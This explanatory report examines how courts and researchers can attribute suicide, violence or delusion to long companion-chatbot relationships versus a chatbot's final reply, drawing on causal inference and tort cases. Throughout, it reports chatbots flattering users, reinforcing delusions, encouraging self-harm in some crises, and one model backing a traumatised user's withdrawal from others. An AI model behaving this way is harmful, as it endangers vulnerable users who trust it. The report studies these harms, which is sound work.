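# Attributing harm to months of companion chatbot conversation: the final reply and the long influence before it

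## What the problem is and what a reader needs to know first

A companion chatbot is one that people use over time for company, affection or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that. Some users have come to serious harm after long periods of such conversation, including suicide, violence and delusions that led to a stay in a psychiatric ward. Families, courts and regulators then ask what part the chatbot played, and attention tends to go to the last exchange. But any influence the chatbot had may have built up long before that, over months and thousands of messages.

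Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, seconds after an affectionate exchange with a chatbot on the app Character.AI, according to a lawsuit reported by The Independent. He had joined the app ten months earlier. Barron recounts in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) that Setzer began talking to the same character almost daily that summer.

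In this report, a turn is one message by the user or the chatbot. The chat log is the stored record of all conversations between one user and a chatbot. The final reply is the chatbot's last message, or last few messages, before the harm, and the history is everything the two exchanged before that. Cumulative influence is the combined effect of the history on the user's beliefs, attachment, mood or behaviour.

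The history is usually too long to read in one sitting. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,000 messages per person, but the median conversation was only 14 messages long. Someone who opens only a person's last conversation may therefore read about a dozen of those 20,000 messages. Ordinary use varies widely. The ten companion relationships in *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) range from 115 messages in 36 days to 12,627 in 115 days, or about 110 a day.

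### How a companion chatbot produces a reply

A companion chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. Talking to one user does not normally change the model. Companies may train later versions on users' conversations, but within a given version, past conversations affect a reply only through text that the chatbot's software gives the model along with the new message. The text a model can take into account when it writes a reply is called its context window. A message from March that is no longer in the context window, in full or in summary, has no direct effect on what the chatbot writes in September.

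The company's standing instructions usually come first in the context window. They set rules and often a persona with a name, temperament, backstory and relationship to the user. Notes carried over from earlier conversations come next, then the recent turns, then the message the user has just typed. The user normally sees only the turns.

Some models had context windows of more than a million tokens (words or fragments of words) by 2025, as Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), but developers still compress conversation histories. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes a design for simulated chat partners in which the software keeps the latest turns word for word and condenses older ones into a short summary of key facts, emotional changes and commitments. After each session, a separate step updates a long-term file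 on the other person and discards passing events. Under a design like this, a painful conversation in the second week could be reduced to a single line about the user by the sixth month, and that line may be wrong. Behnam and colleagues give the example of a companion that relied on a mistaken note and congratulated its user on a job they were unsure about.

How much carries over depends on the product and the date. In April 2024 ChatGPT gained "saved memories", which relied on strong cues such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats by itself, and in 2026 it began rolling out a more capable version, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI cautions in its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the sources shown below a reply may not include every factor that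 shaped it.

The instructions can matter more than anything in the visible conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal assistant named Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (newer Claude models exist), that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied the persona only on the first turn of each session, although it kept the full conversation. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that a long run of automated check-in messages had displaced the persona. In test sessions, the failure appeared in none of 20 attempts with the persona present on every turn, and in 37 of 40 with it missing after the first turn. Fifteen check-ins made the failure no more likely than one. An investigator with only the transcript could easily have blamed the length of the conversation.

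### The same message on day 1 and day 200

In a harmless example from OpenAI's announcement of its new memory system, a user asks what they need to buy to use a certain kind of flash with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and lights and recommends a part that fits.

Suppose instead that the message is "I'm quitting my job tomorrow." On day 1 the window holds only the company's instructions and that sentence, and a sensible reply asks about savings. By day 200 it may also hold an adoring persona, a stored note that the user's colleagues don't appreciate them, and forty recent turns about a great discovery that the job is getting in the way of. An enthusiastic yes is now much more likely. But the history may not explain the difference between the replies, because most products build some randomness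 into the choice of words, and the company may have changed the model or its instructions since day 1.

A user's message is a poor guide to how much past conversation influences the reply. In a random sample from the *RealCompanion* logs, only 3.4% of users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. But when Behnam and colleagues gave models the same past messages labelled "memories" instead of "earlier messages", the share of replies that mentioned earlier conversations rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, even for messages that the models could have answered without them.

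A longer conversation history can make a chatbot's reply worse or better. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. The chatbot might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the company's safeguards. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described using short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully to an innocent-looking request in a new conversation. Outside tests also find that the effect of history varies by model. In *DelusionEval* (2026), for instance, Moore, Mock and colleagues found that more prior history raised the rate of delusion-linked replies from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since succeeded.

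### Chatbot drift and user drift

Much of the worry about long relationships with chatbots concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A chatbot can be sycophantic without saying anything outright false. Jain and colleagues distinguish excessive agreement and flattery from a subtler form, in which the chatbot frames information from the user's point of view without openly endorsing that view.

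A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that three features of chatbots combine to drive it: they mirror the user's language, generate content tailored to that user, and validate ideas without checking them against reality. This mechanism is a hypothesis, but the back-and-forth can be seen in real logs. In the 19 logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, after a user sent a romantic message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to send one within the next three messages.

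In a spiral, both the chatbot and the user change, and it is better to track each separately. Chatbot drift is change in how the chatbot behaves as a conversation or relationship grows longer. User drift is change in the user's beliefs, attachment or behaviour over the same period, whatever its cause. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example of chatbot drift in which a user confided a traumatic experience to the open model Qwen 3 32B. The model gradually moved away from its default assistant character, presented itself as a uniquely understanding companion and supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people.

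A chatbot's behavior can change without the user changing, and the reverse is also true. A chatbot may grow steadily more romantic with someone who treats the conversation as fiction and whose life goes on as before. Or it may be just as warm and agreeable on day 200 as on day 1 while the user gives up friends, sleep and outside opinions. So an evaluator who finds no drift in the chatbot's behavior can't conclude that it did no harm. Two hundred days of constant flattery could change a person a great deal, and a reply that was harmless on day 1 may be dangerous to the same user by day 200.

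User drift doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it, because people's moods and social lives change over months anyway. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) raises this problem about an earlier experiment in which heavier ChatGPT users became lonelier and socialised less. That experiment had no comparison group without the chatbot, so some of the change may have reflected trends in the wider population.

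### Rival accounts that can fit one log

In a hypothetical six-month chat log, a user's messages climb from ten a day to two hundred, the user stops mentioning friends, and the user sounds more hopeless every month. The chatbot is affectionate throughout. Its last reply is bad, and the user comes to harm that night.

The final reply may have caused the harm, if the user was still undecided when the chatbot encouraged them and a better reply would have kept them safe that night. Chatbots do sometimes encourage self-harm in a crisis and sometimes discourage it. In the 19 logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

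The harm may instead have come from the earlier conversations. On this account, six months of conversation had replaced the people who might have noticed the problem, and had taught the user to see things in a way that made almost any last message dangerous. Correcting the final reply alone would have changed little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) offers some support from a follow-up study of chatbot users, in which sustained companionship predicted lower later well-being through less contact with other people. However, a third factor could have caused both the companionship and the decline.

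A chat log would look much the same whether the chatbot caused a person's decline or the person was already deteriorating and turned to the chatbot because of it. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* calls it equally plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that people in a first episode of psychosis often look up their strange experiences online, and a chatbot can now take the place of the search engine. Sometimes there is another obvious possible cause, such as substance use in the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Large surveys don't establish which came first either. Among 20,847 US adults in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, daily users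 of AI had more depressive symptoms, which would be expected whether AI use worsened mood or low mood increased AI use.

The chatbot may also have delayed or reduced the harm. Without it, the user in the imagined log might have reached the same point in the second month. This possibility is easy to overlook because harm that was avoided leaves little trace. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* gives some reason to take it seriously. In a sample from Guangzhou, it found less loneliness among people who used AI for companionship, although the users who depended on it emotionally were lonelier than the other users. The study measured everyone only once, so it cannot show that the chatbot helped, just as the depression survey cannot show that AI caused harm.

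Several of these accounts may be true of one person. Depression can lead someone to a chatbot, months of conversation can deepen the depression, and a last reply can remove a remaining hesitation. Plaintiffs don't have to choose one account at the outset. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case summary by the Setzer family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law, alleges both months of manipulation and a death immediately after the final message.

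### Who needs an answer, and to which question

To decide liability for one event, a court looks back at one person, one product and one sequence of messages, and asks whether the defendant's conduct caused this harm in the sense the law requires. The average effect on other users, whether strong or weak, won't settle that question.

Regulators, company safety teams and outside evaluators mostly care about expected harm across many current and future users. Their work does not require them to establish why a particular user died. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output in general. Safety teams count undesired replies. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, for example, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its own standards had become 65% to 80% less frequent.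 Outside evaluators run similar counts.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and 1,200 of them suffer some serious harm in a year, compared with 1,000 if they had not used it. A regulator can reasonably attribute the 200 extra cases to the product and demand changes. Now suppose one of the 1,200 sues, and nothing else is known about the plaintiff. If the chatbot caused 200 of the harms and prevented none, the chance that it caused this one is one in six. If it caused 500 and prevented 300, the net increase is still 200, but the chance is five in twelve. A court could determine which situation it is in only from evidence about individuals, such as the chat log.

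## Stating the causal question precisely

Asking whether the final reply or the relationship caused the harm combines several questions, and their answers can differ for the same person. A cause makes a difference compared with some alternative, so each question is incomplete until someone states what would have happened instead.

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the standard definition of a causal effect with a patient named Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If Zeus would have been alive on that day without the transplant, the transplant caused his death. The definition requires a person, an outcome and two actions to compare. Nobody can observe Zeus's outcome both with and without the transplant, so researchers generally can't determine an effect on one individual from data, and they estimate average effects across groups instead.

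When someone comes to harm after months with a companion chatbot, we can compare what happened with at least three alternatives: the same history ending in a safe final reply, the same final reply following a safe history, and the person never having used a chatbot.

### Choosing the alternative

Changing only the final reply is the clearest way to isolate its effect. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation*, list nine effects that a researcher studying conversations might mean. One is the effect of swapping a single message while everything before it stays fixed. They argue that only this comparison isolates the message, because a different history changes what the same words mean. An assurance that the chatbot understands the user's concern may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissals. Putting the same final reply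 after a safe history therefore measures the effect of the history, and it may describe a conversation that would almost never occur.

A comparison with "no chatbot" also needs to specify what the user would have done instead. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* points out that doing nothing is itself an action. The user might have spent those hours with friends, alone, or on a rival app, and the risk could differ in each case.

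"The relationship" is the vaguest candidate cause. Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. Hernán and Taubman hold that "the effect of obesity" is ill defined, because losing weight by exercise and losing it by liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* replies that on this rule obesity could no longer count as a cause, and that epidemiology has made much of its progress by studying causes of that kind. The objection has merit, because it can be reasonable to conclude that a relationship contributed to a death without specifying exactly what should have replaced it. But anyone who wants to say *how much* it contributed has to choose a replacement, since the amount depends on that choice.

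A workable comparison is with a specific alternative product, such as the same app with a persona that never professes love, or with a daily time limit. Fresh and Shin call the effect of replacing one conversational system with another a policy effect. Because the replacement changes both the history and the final reply, this comparison can't show which of them mattered. "Safe history" needs an equally specific definition, because conversations with a cold but accurate chatbot and with a warm but honest one would both qualify, yet might leave the user in quite different states.

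### An invented example

Each of the four cells below gives an invented risk of serious harm. The users in all four are alike when they start using the chatbot.

| | Safe final reply | Harmful final reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe history** | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| **Harmful history** | 1% | 4% |

Suppose a user with a harmful history and a harmful final reply faced a 4% risk. Making the final reply alone safe would have cut the risk to 1%, a reduction of 3.0 percentage points. Making the history alone safe would have cut it to 0.2%, a reduction of 3.8 points. With both safe, the risk would have been 0.1%, so the total excess is only 3.9 points. One expert could therefore correctly testify that the final reply accounts for 77% of the excess, and another could correctly testify that the history accounts for 97%.

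These shares add up to 174% because they overlap. A harmful reply alone adds 0.1 points to the baseline risk, and a harmful history alone adds 0.9. The other 2.9 points appear only when the two occur together. Removing either one removes all 2.9 points, so both experts counted them.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures can also sum to more than 100%. It proposes weights that always sum to 100% by treating combinations of causes as separate classes. A similar breakdown of the invented example would attribute 3% to the reply alone, 23% to the history alone and 74% to the combination. For most purposes, this is more informative than any two-way split.

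The total excess risk also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose these users had a 4% risk with the chatbot, and would have had a 0.5% risk with no chatbot and a 0.1% risk with a safe one, because a safe one would have done them some good. The excess is then 3.5 percentage points compared with no chatbot and 3.9 compared with a safe chatbot.

### Dividing the excess in two

Sometimes a two-way split is unavoidable, for instance when two companies have to share a bill. Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule for sharing a joint gain or cost in 1953, and Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply it to harms with several wrongdoers in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. Under this rule, each contributor's share is the amount the total increases when that contributor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors one at a time.

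The harmful reply and the harmful history can be added in only two orders. If the reply comes first, it raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the history then raises it to 4%. That credits 0.1 percentage points to the reply and 3.8 to the history. If the history comes first, it raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, and the reply then raises it to 4%. That credits 0.9 points to the history and 3.0 to the reply. Averaging the two orders gives the reply (0.1 + 3.0) / 2 = 1.55 points and the history (3.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 2.35, which add up to the total increase of 3.9.

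This amounts to giving each contributor what it adds alone plus half of the 2.9 points that need both. The data determine the 2.9 points but not how to divide them. Somebody could object that the history came first, so the averaging includes an order of events that never happened. Somebody could also give more than half to whichever part involved the worse misconduct. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, treat the division as a normative question for this sort of reason. They call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that such judgments correspond to different weightings of Shapley's rule. In the invented example, that standard would allow the reply any share from 0.1 to 3.0 points.

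The answer also depends on how many contributors the earlier conversation is divided into. Ferey and Dehez discuss three firms that pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a fish pond, where more than 75 units is lethal. The 50 units can stand for a final reply and each 30 for a month of earlier conversation. If the months count as separate contributors, Shapley's rule assigns the reply two-thirds of the harm, because the reply tips the total past 75 in four of the six possible orders. If the two months count as one contributor, the reply gets half, even though the amounts are the same.

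It may also be unnecessary to divide the harm between the final reply and the history. Ferey and Dehez consider cases with several wrongdoers, but in a chatbot case one company has usually produced both the final reply and the chatbot's side of the history. If that company has to answer for both, it doesn't matter how the 3.9 points are split between them. The split matters more when a claim covers only the reply or only the history, or when different companies were responsible at different times.

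### When the history leads to the final reply

A harmful history can also make a harmful final reply more likely, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose that 5% of final replies are harmful after a safe history and 40% after a harmful one. The overall risk after a safe history is 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 0.2% = 0.105%. After a harmful history it is 60% × 1% + 40% × 4% = 2.2%, so the harmful history raises the risk by about 2.1 percentage points.

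Part of that increase passes through the final reply, and part reaches the user in other ways, such as isolation or attachment. Researchers use mediation analysis to separate the two. Here they would imagine a harmful history after which only 5% of final replies are harmful, the same rate as after a safe history. The risk would then be 95% × 1% + 5% × 4% = 1.15%. So the history adds about 1.05 percentage points even when it doesn't worsen the replies, and another 1.05 by making harmful replies eight times as likely, which someone who blamed only the final reply would overlook.

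This even split is again only one possible answer. If the replies get worse but the history stays safe, the risk rises only from 0.105% to 0.14%, which suggests that just 0.035 percentage points pass through the reply. Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, objects to two-way splits because they aren't unique and hide the interaction between causes. Lee prefers three parts, which in this example would be 0.9 points for the history alone, 0.035 for its effect through the reply alone, and 1.16 for the two in combination. For a company's safety team, though, the 1.05 figure has a practical meaning as the amount of risk they would remove by making final replies after a harmful history as safe as those after a harmless one.

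There is some experimental evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers replaced the first seriously concerning chatbot reply in a conversation with a calmer one, then simulated what followed. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and a difference remained over five further exchanges. These short simulations are very different from six months of conversation with a real person. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a related method that changes one earlier reply but keeps the user's later messages unchanged. This measures how the chatbot's own words affect its later replies, excluding any influence that passes through the user.

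### When the user's state is both a result and a cause

Over thousands of replies, a lonely user's messages may draw more intense replies, which make the user lonelier and so change the next messages. Statisticians call a cause that varies over time like this a time-varying exposure. HIV treatment involved the same kind of feedback. As *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* explains, doctors used to start treatment only when a patient's count of certain immune cells fell below a threshold. The treatment then raised the count, and both the count and the treatment affected the patient's health.

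Analysts usually deal with a confounder, something that influences both the exposure and the outcome, by comparing people who have the same value of it. That method fails here because earlier replies can change the confounder, and adjusting for it hides any harm they caused by changing it. Suppose, in another invented example, that a month of flattering replies raises the share of users who have withdrawn from their friends from 20% to 60%. In the second month everyone gets plain replies, and 3% of the withdrawn users come to harm, compared with 0.5% of the others. The flattery has doubled the overall risk, from 1% to 2%. But an analyst who adjusts for withdrawal compares withdrawn users with one another, finds a 3% risk whether or not they were flattered, and wrongly concludes that flattery made no difference.

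Ignoring withdrawal doesn't work either once the second month's replies vary. If withdrawn users invite more flattery and are already at higher risk, the later flattery will look more dangerous than it is. The analyst therefore needs to adjust for withdrawal to study the second month, but can't do so in the usual way when studying the first.

Adjusting for withdrawal can remove the effect of flattery that runs through withdrawal, and it can also create a false association. *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data* describes both problems. Suppose flattery and bereavement both make people withdraw, and the analyst can't observe bereavement. Among withdrawn users, those whose chatbot never flattered them are then more likely to be bereaved, since something else must have made them withdraw. If bereavement itself raises the risk of harm, flattery could appear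 to protect people.

James Robins developed a family of methods for this situation. One of them, the g-formula, first estimates how the user's state depends on earlier replies, and how harm depends on both the state and the replies. It then calculates what the risk would have been if everyone had received a chosen sequence of replies, with their state developing as it would have under that sequence. The 1% and 2% in the flattery example come from a small calculation of this kind: 20% × 3% + 80% × 0.5% = 1%, and 60% × 3% + 40% × 0.5% = 2%. As *gfoRmula* cautions, the method relies on untestable assumptions, including that researchers have measured enough of the confounders. Confounders such as a breakup or a change of medication may not appear in a chat log.

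Even a randomised experiment doesn't remove the difficulty if the question is about the conversation itself. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll starts trading insults. Their conversations become very different because of who they are. Long conversation histories are also nearly unique, so few comparable users received a different next message.

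It is easier to establish what influenced a chatbot's reply than what influenced a doctor's decision. A doctor may react to a patient's face, while a text-only chatbot can react to the user's mood only as far as it shows in the context window. If investigators have everything that was in the window, they have everything through which the user's hidden traits could have influenced a given reply, and the remaining variation comes from the model's built-in randomness. They still won't know how the user would have responded to a different reply.

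### Joint causes and the NESS test

In the four-cell example, removing either part prevented most of the excess risk, but in other cases removing only one part could prevent none of it. Suppose the risk is 0.1% with neither a harmful history nor a harmful final reply, and 4% with either or both. When both are harmful, making only one of them safe would leave the risk at 4%, while making both safe would lower it by 3.9 percentage points.

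Lawyers know this problem, overdetermination, from a case in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened, so a strict but-for test would excuse both people who lit them.

The best-known repair is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. It counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. Each fire passes, because each was enough without the other. Hart and Honoré had developed a largely identical idea before the legal scholar Richard Wright gave the test its name and best-known form in 1985, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. The test also handles causes too weak to do the damage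 alone. Ferey and Dehez take an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, in which three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain. Any two of them would have been enough, so no one person was necessary, but each was a necessary member of a sufficient pair.

Months of conversation resemble the car with thousands of people leaning on it. If two hundred days of encouragement to withdraw from friends were more than enough to isolate someone, no single day was necessary, but nearly every day belongs to some set of days that would have been just enough. The Restatement accepts this result for toxic substances, and counts every dose before the disease as a factual cause when someone received more than the dose needed to cause it. An obvious objection is that almost every message in a long chat log then becomes a "cause", so the word stops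 being useful.

Part of the objection is easy to answer. A message that adds nothing to any sufficient set isn't a cause under the test, which probably excludes a recipe for soup but doesn't exclude ten thousand small compliments. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates the question of what caused a harm from the questions of who is legally responsible and who must pay. On this view, a long list of causes isn't a problem, because other rules decide which of them matter. The view is coherent, but it doesn't give an evaluator a way to rank the ten thousand compliments.

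It is better to test a pattern of messages than to test each message separately. Justice Edelman, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, points out that even a simple causal test leaves open how to describe the event in question. An investigator could describe it, for example, as four months of discouraging the user from seeing friends, and ask whether that pattern was a necessary part of what led to the harm. Researchers can similarly study what Fresh and Shin call a dosage effect, the effect of cumulative exposure to some feature of a conversation. Fresh and Shin note that one rude sentence may not matter much, but repeated rudeness might. Estimates of a dosage effect can still be confounded, because users who receive a large dose usually differ from those who receive a small one.

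The harder problem for the NESS test is sufficiency. A strong enough fire will burn down a house, but in the original invented example, even a harmful history followed by a harmful reply leaves 96% of users without serious harm. A sufficient set of conditions would have to include facts about the person, such as an earlier depression or an argument that evening, and nobody can list them all. The same person may also have been exposed to several sufficient sets at once, which *Unraveling Causality* identifies as a complication in linking sufficient sets to the comparison of alternatives. An investigator can therefore use the NESS test to decide what to look for, but needs evidence about how this person came to harm to judge whether a particular pattern of messages helped to complete a sufficient set.

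## What courts require, and how they have weighed last words against long pressure

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant behaved unreasonably, whether that behaviour was a cause in fact of the harm, and whether the behaviour and the harm are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A defendant can lose on every point even though many other things contributed, so the court does not have to say what fraction of a death was due to the final reply.

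### Cause in fact

Courts usually apply the but-for test. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Both the final reply and the history can meet this test. In the earlier four-cell example, a safe final reply would have cut the risk from 4% to 1%, and a safe history would have cut it to 0.2%. If the safe messages would not have harmed anyone who was otherwise unharmed, a safe final reply would have spared three in four of the harmed users, and a safe history 19 in 20. Both figures are above one half, so a jury that trusted them could find that the final reply and the history were each a but-for cause.

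California juries are asked whether a defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, rather than its "proximate cause." In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a twelve-year-old boy who could not swim drowned on an outing to a lake with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but decided that their negligence was not the proximate cause of his death. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have used the substantial factor test, partly because the word "proximate" can lead jurors to look for whatever was nearest to the harm in time or space. Someone who starts reading a chat log at the last page can easily make the same mistake. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian cites *Mitchell* and expects causation to decide the negligence claims in the pending chatbot suits.

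California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, and it need not be the only cause. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In most cases, then, the test gives the same answer as but-for, as the California Supreme Court acknowledged in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), even though it sounds looser. The two tests give different answers mainly when each of several causes would have been enough alone, as with the merging fires.

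*Rutherford* also dealt with the problem that nobody can tell which asbestos fibres started a particular cancer. The court let plaintiffs prove causation by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to the total dose they inhaled, and so to their risk. A user harmed after months of flattery might want to argue in the same way, without identifying which of thousands of messages did the damage. But the court wrote that rule for asbestos cancers, where scientists already had strong evidence that a larger dose meant a higher risk. No comparable body of evidence exists yet for companion chatbots.

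### Legal cause and foreseeability

The causes in fact of any harm go back without limit. Whoever gave the user a phone, for example, is probably a but-for cause of everything that happened on it. Courts narrow these causes using the rule of legal cause, which older cases call proximate cause.

Many American courts ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. The Restatement (Third) of Torts illustrates this with someone who hands a loaded gun to a child. That person is liable if the gun goes off, but not if the child drops it and breaks a toe. If a company carelessly fails to test how its chatbot answers suicidal users, a user's suicide is one of those risks, but a wrist injury from months of typing is not.

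Foreseeability is part of the same inquiry. A defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not the exact person or sequence of events. Even if the conversation history did not change the user, it can matter here as evidence of what the company could have foreseen when the chatbot wrote its final reply. On day 1 the company knows almost nothing about the user, but by day 200 its servers may hold dozens of messages about wanting to die. Whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed is a separate and unsettled question.

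A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as breaking the link between earlier conduct and the harm. The act generally has to be extraordinary, and it doesn't break the link if it is something the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked can't escape responsibility because a burglar committed the theft. In a chatbot case, the company may point to a quarrel that evening or to the user's own decision. It would have trouble arguing that the chatbot's final reply cut off its responsibility for the earlier conversations, since its own product generated both.

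### When a suicide breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that supersedes earlier causes. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company*, from the early 1880s, a passenger hurt in a rail collision became insane and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the collision was not the proximate cause of his death, because his own act was a new cause and not a natural result of the railway's negligence.

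Courts have since made large exceptions, including one for cases where the defendant's wrong caused the mental condition that led to the suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood what they were doing and could have controlled the impulse, but can be liable if the injury left them unable to control it. If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

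This exception makes the history relevant. A single reply will seldom give a healthy person an uncontrollable impulse, so a plaintiff who relies on *Tate* against a careless company will usually need to show a decline over weeks or months and link it to the chatbot.

A second exception covers those who have taken charge of someone's safety, such as psychiatric hospitals and jails. Preventing suicide is part of their job, so the suicide can't excuse them. California has kept this group small. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), its Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide. A chatbot that offers comfort without a licence looks more like those pastors than like a psychiatrist. But the pastors weren't selling a product, and the court rejected a claim that they had failed to prevent a death, which differs from a claim that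 a chatbot's reply encouraged one.

English law has moved further from the old rule. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident had left a worker with severe depression, and he killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held the employer responsible for the death because the depression had impaired his judgment so badly that the judges did not regard the suicide as a free and informed choice. A long interval therefore doesn't by itself break the chain of causation if something continuous connects the original harm to the death.

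Defendants also have to take their victims as they find them. If a push that would bruise most people fractures an unusually thin skull, whoever pushed pays for the fracture. Many courts apply the same rule to psychological vulnerability, so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that the messages wouldn't have harmed most users. The rule extends liability for harm the defendant caused, but it doesn't prove causation, so it doesn't help a user who would have reached the same crisis on the same night without the chatbot. If the user was already ill, the company owes damages only for making the illness worse.

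### How the claim decides which messages matter

Two lawyers can read the same chat log and properly concentrate on different parts of it, because they have to prove different things.

A plaintiff who alleges defective design must show that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Suppose the alleged defect is a memory system that keeps feeding an adoring persona back into the context window. Every reply that the system shaped is then a result of the defect, so the relevant conduct runs from the first month to the last. The final reply is useful evidence, perhaps the most vivid in the log, but the claim doesn't depend on it.

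A failure-to-warn claim also covers a long period, since the company failed to warn each day it stayed silent. Causation depends on what the user or a parent would have done with a warning. That tends to direct attention to the beginning of the relationship, or to when danger first became visible.

In incitement claims, by contrast, what someone said last matters a great deal. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over Ozzy Osbourne's songs after their 19-year-old son spent an evening listening to them and then killed himself. A California appeal court threw the case out because the songs did not call for a particular act at a particular time. It also observed that no one had urged or interacted with any individual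 listener in real time. A chatbot does interact with individual users, but it has no speaker whose purpose a court can readily identify.

Assisted-suicide laws can be narrower still. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to die. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide as violations of free speech, but kept the ban on assisting it, which can cover words that directly help a particular person. Under such a rule, a prosecutor needs specific messages and could not rely on six months of despairing conversation alone.

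### Commonwealth v. Carter: the last instruction

Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. He and his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, had communicated mostly by text and phone. At first she urged him to get treatment, but in the final two weeks she encouraged him to kill himself, dismissed his worries about his family and scolded him for delaying. On the night of his death he became frightened and broke off the attempt, and Carter told him over the phone to go back.

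Judge Lawrence Moniz heard the case without a jury in 2017 and considered the two periods separately. He found that Carter's conduct between 30 June and 12 July was wanton and reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved that it caused the death. Roy had done his own research and preparation. But he broke what Moniz called the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped. Carter then told him to resume, although she knew how afraid he was, and afterwards she neither called for help nor told him to stop. Moniz convicted her of involuntary manslaughter based on that instruction and her failure to act.

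The earlier messages were still relevant to the courts' reasoning. When the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed the prosecution to go ahead in 2016, it reasoned that the relationship may have given Carter's last words more force than words alone would have had. It upheld the conviction in 2019 on the view that her pressure had overpowered Roy's will to live. The courts in *Carter* saw a combined effect of the earlier pressure and the last words, like the one in the four-cell example, and attached legal responsibility to the last step.

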